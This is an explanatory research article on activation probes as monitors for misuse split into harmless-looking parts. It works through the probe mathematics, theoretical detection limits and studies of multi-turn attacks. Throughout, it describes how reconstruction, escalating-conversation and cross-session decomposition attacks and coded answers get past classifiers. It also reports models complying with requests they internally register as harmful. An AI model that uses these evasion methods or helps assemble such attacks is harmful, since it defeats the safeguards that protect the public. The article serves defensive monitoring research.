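# Activation probes as monitors for misuse assembled from harmless-looking parts

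## Misuse assembled from harmless parts, and how an activation probe works

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states while the model runs and uses them to score the text for some property, such as whether the user wants help with a cyberattack. Google and Anthropic have run such probes on their commercial models to watch for misuse. Composed misuse, in which the parts look harmless but their combination is harmful, is hard for any monitor to detect.

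Memes can also combine harmless parts into something harmful. The caption "love the way you smell today" and a photograph of a skunk are each harmless alone, but together they make an insult. The example comes from *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (2020), which describes the winning entry in Facebook's contest for detecting hateful memes. In the contest's test data, 40% of the memes were hateful only because of how the words and picture combined, and 10% were hateful because of the words or the picture alone. According to *Feels Bad Man* (2022), a later study of the same data, the organisers also included harmless look-alikes so that a classifier given only the caption or only the picture would perform poorly.

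### Where the parts meet

With language models the parts are usually pieces of text. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal definition. Write h for a harmful aim and q₁, …, qₖ for a series of requests. The series is an attack of this type if

q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i,

where ⊨ stands for "is enough to accomplish". Together the requests achieve the aim, and no single request does. The definition concerns what the requests accomplish, not how they look. A request can fall well short of the aim and still be alarming, so the attacker also has to find a split in which no piece alarms the monitor.

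The definition covers parts that are combined within one prompt, over one conversation, or outside the model. Where they are combined matters a great deal for a monitor.

In a reconstruction attack, the harmless-looking parts are all in one prompt. The attacker breaks a harmful question into fragments, scatters them through a longer, otherwise ordinary text, and asks the model to reassemble the question and answer it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks of this kind that got past Anthropic's previous safeguards. In the paper's example, the fragments are spread across a computer program.

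An escalating conversation moves from harmless to harmful requests over several turns. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, generated a test set of such conversations at Google DeepMind. Each one starts with benign or ambiguous questions about computer security and ends with openly malicious ones. A filter that checks single turns could still catch those last questions, though late. It would have more trouble with a final turn like "now do the same for the other one", which can't be understood without the history. The experiments in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) vary this history, giving the model either the full conversation or only the current user turn.

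*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a decomposition attack in three steps. The attacker splits a task into sub-tasks that seem benign, gives each one to the model, and then uses the collected answers to solve the original task. The attacker needs no jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety measures), because the model would answer each question for anybody. The procedure assumes the attacker cannot do the sub-tasks unaided but can assemble the results.

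The idea predates the current wave of papers. *LLM Censorship* (2023) described it as "Mosaic Prompts" and concluded that no content filter can guarantee safety without also severely restricting the model's usefulness.

Researchers use "decomposition" loosely, which can mislead. Pramod and colleagues put all the sub-requests of an attack into a single transcript, where a monitor can read them together. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), the fragments arrive in separate sessions, so the defender may never see a complete attack. Good results on single transcripts are therefore not evidence that a detector works across separate sessions. Reserving the term "decomposition attack" for requests that reach the model separately is safer.

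*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared three ways of delivering the same harmful tasks to nine commercial models. Isak and Dressman had an expert split two tasks, one physical and one digital, into sub-tasks. They then sent the sub-tasks in a single prompt, over successive turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions, with 20 runs of each combination. They measured success with a checklist of capabilities obtained, setting the threshold at half the items. Average success rose from 18.7% with one prompt to 26% over one conversation and 37.4% across sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failed attempts, which suggests that the models recognised less of what was happening. Two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase. The experiment tested the safeguards that came with the models, not an activation probe.

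### What each kind of classifier reads

An input filter classifies the prompt before the model answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic built one by further training a language model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

Composed misuse gets past single-prompt filters for different reasons depending on its form. In a reconstruction attack, the prompt contains all the material for the harmful question but never states it in readable form. A filter that recognises the whole question may miss it when it is split up, and to detect it reliably the filter would have to reassemble it as the model does. In an escalating conversation, the filter does not have the earlier turns that give the latest one its meaning. Giving it the whole conversation fixes that particular problem.

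A decomposition attack is worse because every prompt may be harmless on its own. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) uses the term "stateless" for a safeguard that decides from the current request alone. Such a safeguard can be enough when the attacker asks for the harmful thing directly. But if the attacker splits the task into requests that ordinary users also make, a stateless safeguard can't block the attacker without blocking those users too. The defender then needs a stateful monitor, which keeps a record of a user's earlier requests and judges them together. However, unrelated harmless requests can look like an attack when merged into one record.

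Sharma and colleagues paired their input filter with an output classifier, which scores the answer token by token as the model writes and stops the model when the score passes a threshold. This helps against a reconstruction attack, since a plainly worded harmful answer is recognisable however well the attacker hid the question. The classifier is weaker against coded answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get the model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, and the substitutions are explained in the prompt, which the output classifier does not have access to.

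Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt and the conversation before it. They compared it with the older pair of classifiers by red-teaming, or paying people to try to defeat the safeguards. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by about half. This comparison is uncertain because the second rate rests on only two vulnerabilities and the two systems guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in models matters much. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

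All of these were text classifiers, which are separate language models that read the words. None of them helps much against a decomposition attack, in which the question and answer in every exchange can be harmless.

An activation probe can take any of these positions. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes only on prompts, which makes them input filters. Cunningham and colleagues run theirs throughout the model's answer, as exchange classifiers. Unlike a text classifier, a probe works from the model's activations.

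### Building a linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer, and in a large model it contains several thousand numbers. As the model works through the layers, it mixes in information from earlier tokens in the same session, but not from previous sessions. The word "it" in the sixth turn of a conversation therefore has a different activation depending on what the first five turns were about.

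A probe reuses activations that the model already computes to answer, so it needs far less compute than a second language model, which must process the whole text again.

To build a probe, the developer first runs a few thousand texts through the model and saves the activation vectors from a chosen layer. There is no settled rule for choosing the layer. Kramár and colleagues use one from the middle of the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried several and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Cunningham and colleagues join the vectors from all layers into one long vector, and their probe got worse when they used fewer layers.

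Next, each text needs a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Security specialists labelled the short attack prompts in the Google data, while McKenzie and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, and checked samples by hand. The label usually applies to the whole text and does not mark the token where the harm begins. This is a drawback for composed misuse, where most of the text may be harmless.

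The probe itself consists of a weight for each number in the activation, written together as w, and one further number b, the bias. For an activation x the score is

p = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w·x is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function σ maps the total into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that make the scores agree with the labels as closely as possible. The usual measure of disagreement, or loss, is binary cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a harmful text with score p and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. For a harmful text, a score of 0.89 gives a loss of 0.12, and a score of 0.27 would give a loss of 1.31. An optimisation routine adjusts w and b in small steps until the average loss stops falling, leaving the language model unchanged.

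A text has many tokens and therefore many activations, so an aggregation rule combines the scores for single tokens into one score for the text. The simplest rule averages w·x over the tokens before applying the sigmoid. Nonlinear probes first put the activation through a small neural network.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an activation has only three entries, each text yields a single activation, and fitting has produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1.

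| Text | Activation x | w·x + b | Score p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless request | (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Harmless request that resembles an attack | (1.1, 0.4, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Open attack | (1.5, 0.3, 0.8) | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| Disguised attack | (1.0, 0.2, 0.4) | 1.0 | 0.73 |

For the open attack, the sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 3.1. Adding the bias gives 2.1, and σ(2.1) is 0.89. The last step is to set a threshold and flag every text that scores above it. A threshold of 0.5 flags everything in the table except the ordinary request.

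### Errors, and the threshold behind them

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of attacks that a detector fails to flag. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. In the table, a threshold of 0.5 gives a miss rate of 0 and a false alarm rate of one half. Raising the threshold to 0.8 swaps the two rates, because the probe then misses the disguised attack and flags neither harmless request. The probe's weights are the same at both thresholds, but someone who saw only the error rates might think they came from two different detectors.

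A third measure, the AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table has four pairs of an attack and a harmless case, and the probe ranks three correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. In the fourth pair, the disguised attack scores 0.73 and the harmless case 0.77.

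All of these figures depend on the harmless cases in the test. A hard negative is a harmless case built or chosen because it resembles an attack, like the second row of the table or the look-alikes in the meme contest. Kramár and colleagues used benign security questions as hard negatives, such as a request to explain how a well-known past breach happened. Their simplest linear probe had a false alarm rate of about 1% on ordinary short requests and 11.4% on these hard negatives. The rate also rose, from 0.3% to 14.1%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same classification. For escalating conversations, the team also generated benign conversations that stay on security topics for several turns. Without hard negatives in the test, a detector could score well just by reacting to the subject.

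McKenzie and colleagues found that sort of error in a probe for "high-stakes" conversations, where the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. The probe flagged a message about a person who had gone out through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery. It classified the same message as low-stakes when the word "emergency" was removed.

These results also show why AUROC alone is a poor guide. The probe's AUROC, averaged over the test sets, was above 0.91, but at a false alarm rate of 1% it caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language model in the comparison. The probe also had a higher AUROC than Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model working from a prompt, but did worse than that model at the 1% false alarm rate. This happened because AUROC includes performance at every threshold, even those at which a detector flags a third of all harmless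 traffic. The probe did much better at those loose thresholds, which is useful if a flag only triggers a second check but not if it blocks the user.

This problem is worse when attacks are rare. If a service has a million conversations a day and a hundred of them are attacks, a detector that catches 43% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate finds 43 attacks and flags about 10,000 harmless conversations.

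To compare two detectors fairly, researchers must first decide how many false alarms each may raise, then set the thresholds to match and count the misses. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they compared their probe with text classifiers, setting every one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Pramod and colleagues, who tested only text monitors, allowed a 10% false-alarm rate. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold with the lowest weighted sum of errors. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss, and a miss two and a half times as much as a false alarm on a hard negative. Each of these choices reflects a judgment about how serious each kind of error is, and a different judgment could change how the detectors rank.

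The threshold also has to be set on data outside the test, since otherwise each detector gets the setting that happens to suit the test cases. Pramod and colleagues measured that advantage. They scored each monitor by the share of attacks it first flagged no earlier than the model's first harmful step and no later than the completion of the aim. Their main results used thresholds picked on the test data. When they set the thresholds on separate data instead, the score for split-up tasks dropped by about 0.12 on average, for monitors whose best score had been 0.50.

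### From image models to chatbots

Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the method its name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. To learn what the layers of an image classifier do, they fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer and measured how well it could identify the object in the picture. They compared probes to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without changing the system. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the end of the network. This surprised them, because the training objective applies directly only to the final layer.

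Other researchers later trained probes on language models to detect false statements and deception. McKenzie and colleagues moved the technique towards routine monitoring in 2025. They trained probes on synthetic conversations, tested them on data from quite different sources, and found that they performed roughly as well as medium-sized language models with about a millionth of the compute. They also tried probes as the first stage of a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more. Their probes were meant to detect high-stakes conversations, which include misuse but also cases such as a worried patient's question.

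By January 2026, probes had been used on commercial models. Kramár and colleagues reported that their findings had informed the probes Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a cascade with a linear probe as its first stage on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was a shadow deployment, so the system scored real conversations without acting on the results.

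## What a probe can and cannot detect in principle

More training data or a better choice of layer can fix some of a probe's misses, but better training cannot fix those that result from how language models process text or from how closely an attacker's requests resemble everyone else's.

### One session at a time

A token's activation can reflect earlier text from the same session, but not later text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that in a text x₁, …, x_T, the activation at position t depends only on x₁, …, x_t.

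Suppose a user asks q₁ on Monday and q₂ in a new session on Tuesday. The activations for q₂ depend only on the text of Tuesday's session, so a probe gives q₂ the same score whether or not the user asked q₁. No probe can detect the combination from those activations. This limit doesn't apply if the service copies notes from earlier sessions into the prompt, because the activations then depend on those notes too. A stateful monitor could store the probe's scores from both days and add them up, but neither score would reflect the other request.

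Order also matters within a session. If the second part of an attack ends at token 900 of a 1,000-token prompt, only the last hundred or so activations can reflect both parts. Suppose a linear probe's sum w·x + b is −2 for each of the first 900 tokens and +6 for each of the last 100. The average is −1.2, which the sigmoid turns into a harmless-looking 0.23, although each of the last 100 tokens would score above 0.99 by itself. A probe that runs while the model writes its answer has an advantage, because every answer token comes after the whole prompt.

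Within a session, a model's activation at the last token almost always identifies the whole conversation, including scattered fragments. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same last-token activation in a model with random starting weights, smooth components and any finite number of training steps. Billions of comparisons on six models found no matching activations. Someone could still create a match deliberately, for instance by giving two words the same starting vector, and rounding the model's numbers (quantisation) can also merge activations. The differences between activations may also be tiny, and a probe could not learn to use such small differences from a few thousand examples.

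### What a probe gains over a text classifier

An activation cannot contain more information than the text behind it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves this for BERT, an older language model, using the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing can lose information but never add any. A text classifier with unlimited computing power and training data could therefore match any probe that reads the same session. The probe's advantage is that the model may already have done work the classifier would have to repeat. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) formalizes this idea by counting only the information that a learner can extract from a limited set of examples, which processing can increase.

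Recognizing a harmful prompt can take a lot of computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) covers prompt filters that run faster than the model they protect. Its proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. If such puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model and some attacker for which every much faster filter fails. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. Still, a reconstruction attack looks like a mild version of this attack, with scattered fragments in place of the puzzle.

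*LLM Censorship* makes a related argument about answers. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can undo. Any innocent answer could then be a harmful one in code, so a consistent filter has to allow everything or nothing. Real models make mistakes with complicated codes, which weakens the first assumption.

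Both results concern filters that see only text. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters cannot ensure safety without access to the model's internals. This doesn't rule out activation probes, but it isn't evidence that they work. A probe can also run too early. If the model solves the puzzle only while writing its answer, the activations on the prompt won't contain the solution.

### Pairs that a linear probe cannot separate

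A linear probe can fail even when both parts are in the same session. For example, a burglar might need to know where a key is hidden and the address of the house it opens. Key 1, hidden at A1, opens the house at address B1, and key 2, hidden at A2, opens the house at address B2. The matching pairs A1B1 and A2B2 are harmful, while A1B2 and A2B1 are useless to the burglar.

Suppose the model registers each part but does not relate them, so the activation for a pair is just a vector for A plus a vector for B. The linear score is then also a sum, in which each part makes a fixed contribution. With invented contributions of 3 for A1, 1 for A2, 2 for B1 and 0 for B2, and a bias of 0, the scores before the sigmoid are:

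| | Address B1 | Address B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Key A1** | 5 (harmful) | 3 (harmless) |
| **Key A2** | 3 (harmless) | 1 (harmful) |

The two harmful scores add up to 6, and so do the two harmless ones. The totals would be equal with any weights, because each contains A1, A2, B1 and B2 exactly once. A threshold t that separated the pairs would need both harmful scores above t, for a total above 2t, and both harmless scores at or below t, for a total of at most 2t. Since the totals are equal, no such threshold exists. Applying the sigmoid doesn't change this, because it preserves the order of the scores. If the four pairs are equally common, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights, and no threshold classifies more than three of the four correctly.

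This requires only addition and is a variant of an old result. Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that the perceptron, an early linear classifier, cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. According to *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017), very little research on perceptrons followed until about the 1980s.

The failure occurs only with this crossed pattern. If A1B1 were the only harmful pair, contributions of 1 for A1, 1 for B1 and 0 for the rest would give it a score of 2 and every other pair at most 1, so a threshold of 1.5 would separate it from the others. A linear probe can therefore catch a pair whose parts are each slightly suspicious, but it fails when swapping parts between two harmful pairs produces two harmless ones. Hard negatives made by re-pairing the parts of real attacks would have this pattern, so they would be a demanding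 test.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average does not solve the problem if each token's activation reflects only one of the parts. If neither harmless pair contains a token that scores above the threshold, then none of the four parts does, so the probe misses the harmful pairs too. A nonlinear probe that scores tokens one at a time fails in the same way, because its network never receives both parts together.

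What would help is an interaction, meaning something in the activation that depends on the pair and not only on its parts. Write x(AB) for the activation of a pair and define

Δ = x(A1B1) + x(A2B2) − x(A1B2) − x(A2B1).

For a plain sum, Δ is zero. If the model computes whether the key fits the house and the result appears in the activation, Δ is nonzero and a linear probe can use it. A nonzero Δ is necessary but not sufficient for detection, since the interaction may be too small to distinguish from other differences between texts. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't guarantee a nonzero Δ, because the four activations can all be different while Δ is exactly zero.

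### New pairs and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe that receives both parts in one vector can learn the four pairs by heart. Whether it can then handle a fifth is less clear. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked this out for kernel models, a class of classifiers that approximates some neural networks and is simple enough for exact proofs. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they have in common. For a pair from the training data, the model's output then has the form

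f₁(A) + f₂(B) + f₁₂(A, B),

where the last term can fit any label. For a new pair the last term drops out, and the output is again a plain sum.

If we add a third key and a third house to the example and train on every pair except A3B3, all the training pairs with key 3 or address 3 are harmless. f₁(A3) and f₂(B3) will therefore tend to be low, and the probe will probably pass A3B3 even though it is harmful. Attacks with more parts are a little easier to detect. If a three-part attack contains a pair from the training data, the term for that pair still contributes to the probe's score and may be enough for the probe to recognise the attack.

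Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained several kinds of image network on tasks that such sums can solve, and the theory captured how the networks behaved. The assumption about similarity is the theory's weak point for language models. If the model has already computed that key 3 fits house 3, the activation for A3B3 resembles the one for A1B1 in that respect, although the pairs share no parts. Even a linear probe could then generalise.

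Probe results are easy to misread. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, a linear probe can miss information that is present in a form no weighted sum recovers. A powerful nonlinear probe can learn the task itself, so its success may reveal little about what the model computed. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which measure how well the same probe learns labels unrelated to the model's representations.

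### How much one request can reveal

When an attacker splits a task across sessions, any detector that judges single requests has a further limit, which depends on how unusual the requests are. Let P(r) be the share of attackers' requests that are of type r, and Q(r) the share among ordinary requests. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σ |P(r) − Q(r)|,

where the sum runs over all types of request. It is 0 if attackers and ordinary users ask the same things in the same proportions, and 1 if their requests never overlap. The hit rate is one minus the miss rate. For every detector that sees one request,

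hit rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV.

Flagging requests of type r adds P(r) to the hit rate and Q(r) to the false alarm rate, so it widens the gap between them by P(r) − Q(r). The gap is widest when the detector flags exactly the types that are more common among attacks. Because P and Q both sum to 1, the total excess of P over Q on those types equals the total excess of Q over P on the others, and each total equals TV. Statisticians call this result Le Cam's lemma. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) gives an equivalent form, in which the miss rate plus the false alarm rate is at least 1 − TV.

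As an invented example, sort requests into four types:

| Type of request | Attackers, P | Ordinary users, Q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General explanation | 30% | 50% | −20 |
| Routine code | 35% | 30% | +5 |
| Help with a fault | 25% | 19% | +6 |
| Openly suspicious | 10% | 1% | +9 |

The absolute differences add up to 40 points, and TV is half that, or 0.20. To reach a gap of 20 points, the detector has to flag the last three types, which catches 70% of attackers' requests and 50% of everyone else's. No service could block half its users' requests. If the detector flags only the openly suspicious type, the false alarm rate falls to 1% and the hit rate to 10%, about half the 21% that the bound allows. So the bound can be loose at the low false alarm rates that matter in practice.

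TV also limits the other usual measures. With equal numbers of attacks and ordinary requests, the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV), or 60% here. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) uses this formula in a study of attackers who spread their scouting of a web service over many identities. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that the AUROC is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, which gives 0.68 in the example. The best detector for these four types has an AUROC of about 0.63. Catching 90% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

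These limits apply to both probes and text classifiers, because a request's activations are a function of its text, and processing can't increase the distance between the two distributions. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) refers to the "impossibility" of detecting misuse from individual prompts, but the bound supports that word only if TV is close to zero. An attacker can lower TV by choosing sub-tasks that many people need, though some harmful projects may include a step that hardly anyone else asks about. According to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, TV is extremely hard to estimate for text from a finite sample.

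Judging many requests together raises the limit on what a probe can detect. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that any difference between single requests adds up over a long series. However, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) finds a new limit where groups of innocent users behave like coordinated attackers.

### Limiting what the answers give away

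A defender who can't pick out the attackers could instead limit how much anyone learns from the model's answers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of the trade-offs this involves and distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" wants the model to produce a forbidden text, and either gets it or doesn't. An "inferential adversary" wants the answer to a harmful question and is willing to work it out from permitted answers, so it can partly succeed.

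They measure it by the attacker's beliefs. Let p be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before the attack, and p′ the probability afterwards. The leaked information is

p′ · log(p′ / p).

The logarithm measures the relative change in belief, and the factor p′ gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. For example, moving from 0.1 to 0.9 and moving from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold increases. With natural logarithms, the leak is 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, where the attacker still gives the harmful answer less than a 1% chance. If a question has several harmful answers, the total leak is the sum of the leaks for each. Unlike ordinary mutual information, the measure excludes growing confidence in a harmless answer.

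Glukhov and colleagues tried the measure on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, selecting ones that a text classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, flagged as unsafe. A small language model carried out decomposition attacks on a larger model behind that classifier. On biology, with Mistral-7B as the attacker, decomposition leaked 0.95 on average, against 0.43 for an established jailbreaking method, and set off the classifier 0.34 times per attack, against 1.15. Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, though in one of them the difference could easily have been due to chance.

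To guarantee safety, the defender would have to keep the expected leak below a fixed limit for every attacker and every choice of questions. A defence that keeps no history across sessions has to enforce this limit by restricting each answer separately. If each answer leaks at most ε, k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for dependence between the answers that vanishes under certain conditions. The leak allowed per answer therefore shrinks as the number of sessions grows.

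The service can meet the guarantee by withholding answers at random. It gives the real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise, where t is ε, the leak allowed per answer, divided by the largest leak any single answer could cause, capped at 1. Suppose that largest leak is 0.5 and the defender will accept a total of 0.5 over ten sessions. Each answer may then leak 0.05, so t is 0.1 and the service withholds nine answers in ten. Honest users also lose nine tenths of the value wherever the rule applies.

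Glukhov and colleagues also derive a limit on how much an honest user can learn from any mechanism that meets the guarantee. The limit is ε plus an amount that depends on how far the user's subject is from the harmful one and on how strongly the answers point an attacker towards harmless conclusions. Honest users therefore lose little information when their subject is far from the harmful one, but a great deal when they need the same facts as an attacker.

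The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The defender has to specify which answers are harmful and what attackers might already believe, and an expert who lacks one fact differs greatly from a beginner. The guarantee also assumes that an empty answer reveals nothing, although in practice a refusal can be a hint. The measure takes the attacker's own knowledge as its baseline, so it counts facts that a web search would have supplied anyway. Most importantly for monitoring, the random rule treats everyone who sends the same question alike. A detector that could identify likely attackers would let the service withhold answers from them without affecting other users, so the trade-off is not an argument against stateful monitors.

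### Whether models compute the interaction

For parts in a shared session, much depends on the size of Δ, which theory does not determine. A language model could easily compute an interaction. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that if a weighted sum recovers each of two properties with only a small error, one network layer with two neurons is enough to make "both" and "at least one" readable by a linear probe. In the burglary example, a pair is harmful if "key 1" and "address 1" both hold or neither does. That equals 1 − "at least one" + "both", which is another weighted sum. The guarantee does not extend to properties that a linear probe can only just separate.

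However, a model can't do this for everything it reads. The Alignment Forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* discusses a counting argument that the number of possible XOR combinations grows exponentially with the number of properties, so a model can't set aside room for each one. Some may still appear as side effects of other computations. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed in 2024 that linear probes can often read XORs from language models.

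Such by-products can also mislead a probe. If property B never occurs in the training data, a probe meant to detect property A might learn A XOR B instead, and it would then give the wrong answer whenever B appears. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation*, reading the XOR takes much larger weights than reading a single property. Usual training methods favour small weights, so a probe trained on that network would probably learn to detect A.

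How much a model relates the parts may depend on the task. To answer a question whose fragments are scattered through a prompt, the model has to combine them at some point. A model that looks up a key's hiding place and then an address doesn't have to combine the two, and it may give both answers without computing whether the key fits the door at that address. Finding out whether it does requires measuring the activations of real models.

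## Signals of harm that build up over a conversation

In an escalating conversation, researchers can track an attack as its parts combine by checking after each turn how well the model's activations separate it from a harmless conversation. Yelyzaveta Husieva and Lauren Alvarez of TELUS Digital did this in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, using three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B).

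GPT-4o acted as the attacker and followed one of three published methods. In Crescendo, the attacker starts with harmless or mildly suspicious questions and escalates gradually, deleting any turn that the target model refuses. In ActorAttack, it asks about characters connected with the harmful goal and leaves the harmful content until late in the conversation. In X-Teaming, it writes a strategy, then follows that strategy turn by turn. Husieva and Alvarez ran 20 attempts per goal, each at most ten turns long.

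### A direction for harm

Their probe was about as simple as a linear probe can be. If μ_H is the average activation over harmful examples and μ_B the average over harmless ones, the "harm direction" is

v = μ_H − μ_B,

and the score of a new activation x is v·x. With invented averages of (2, 1) for harmful and (1, 3) for harmless examples, v is (1, −2). An activation of (3, 1) then scores 1, and one of (1, 2) scores −3. Nothing has to be fitted step by step, since two averages are enough.

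A direction like this can easily capture the subject of the examples instead of their harmfulness. To reduce that risk, Husieva and Alvarez computed it from 100 harmful goals that each had a harmless partner on the same topic. They made one direction from the goals presented alone, another from the same goals after some harmless filler turns, and a third from the final turns of complete attacks and harmless dialogues. For testing they used 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from a different collection. They always read the activation at the last token of the user's latest message, and they varied what came before it:

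| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full context | The whole conversation up to that turn |
| No context | Only the current user message |
| Neutral context | The plain goal, after harmless filler turns |
| Compressed context | The whole conversation pasted into one user message |

AUROC was substantially higher in the middle and late turns than in the early ones, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. The direction from complete attacks did best overall, though a direction from one attack method worked less well on the others. The signal was strongest in the middle and late layers. Full context generally gave the highest AUROC, and removing the history or pasting it into one message lowered AUROC.

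Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the rise may occur because late turns are more openly harmful. That can't be the whole explanation, because the full conversation works better than the current message alone. But the harmless test goals were mostly everyday questions, such as the entry fees for the Grand Canyon or how to roast a turkey in a bag. A conversation about a sensitive subject accumulates sensitive material, so a detector that reacted only to the subject would also improve with each turn. The benign multi-turn security conversations in the Google data would be a harder test.

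The rise also doesn't demonstrate the interaction Δ that a linear probe needs for crossed pairs, because a plain sum would grow over the conversation too if each turn added a little suspicion to the activation. Finding an interaction would require swapping turns between conversations and checking whether the harmful combinations still stand out.

### Why a model can register harm and still comply

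A model may answer harmful requests even when its activations distinguish harmful conversations well. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) offers an explanation based on single prompts. Chat software adds a few special tokens after the user's message to mark where it ends and the answer begins. Activations cluster by whether the request is harmful at the last token of the message, and by whether the model refuses at the special tokens that follow.

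Removing those special tokens made the models refuse harmful requests less often. The refusal rate fell from 96% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B, from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B, and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2-7B.

Zhao and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding the harm direction could make a model refuse. But in a task they designed to tell the harm and refusal directions apart, adding one had the opposite effect on the reply from adding the other. This is better evidence than a successful probe, since a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

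A model can internally represent a request as harmful and still comply, and it can refuse a request that it represents as harmless. An activation probe could therefore be useful where the model's own refusals fail.

Husieva and Alvarez looked for the same separation in conversations. They computed a second direction at the marker that ends the user's turn, this time by subtracting the average for failed attacks from the average for successful ones. Its cosine similarity to the harm direction was weak, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. They conclude that multi-turn attacks don't succeed by hiding harm from the model, because the harm becomes easier to detect while the refusal-related direction stays largely separate from it.

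I would put less weight on the cosine than on the steering experiments.

Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016. The second direction also represents the attack's outcome, which is only an indirect measure of refusal. An automatic grader scored each final answer, and an attack can fail because the model gave a useless answer without refusing.

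### The same answer after a longer history

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) found that harm became harder to detect as the conversation grew. They studied Llama-3-8B with and without "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the model's activations when it begins to produce harmful content. The developers of circuit breakers had reported that single-turn attacks on the model with this training succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated multi-turn Crescendo attacks succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against that model, and in 64.2% against the version without circuit breakers.

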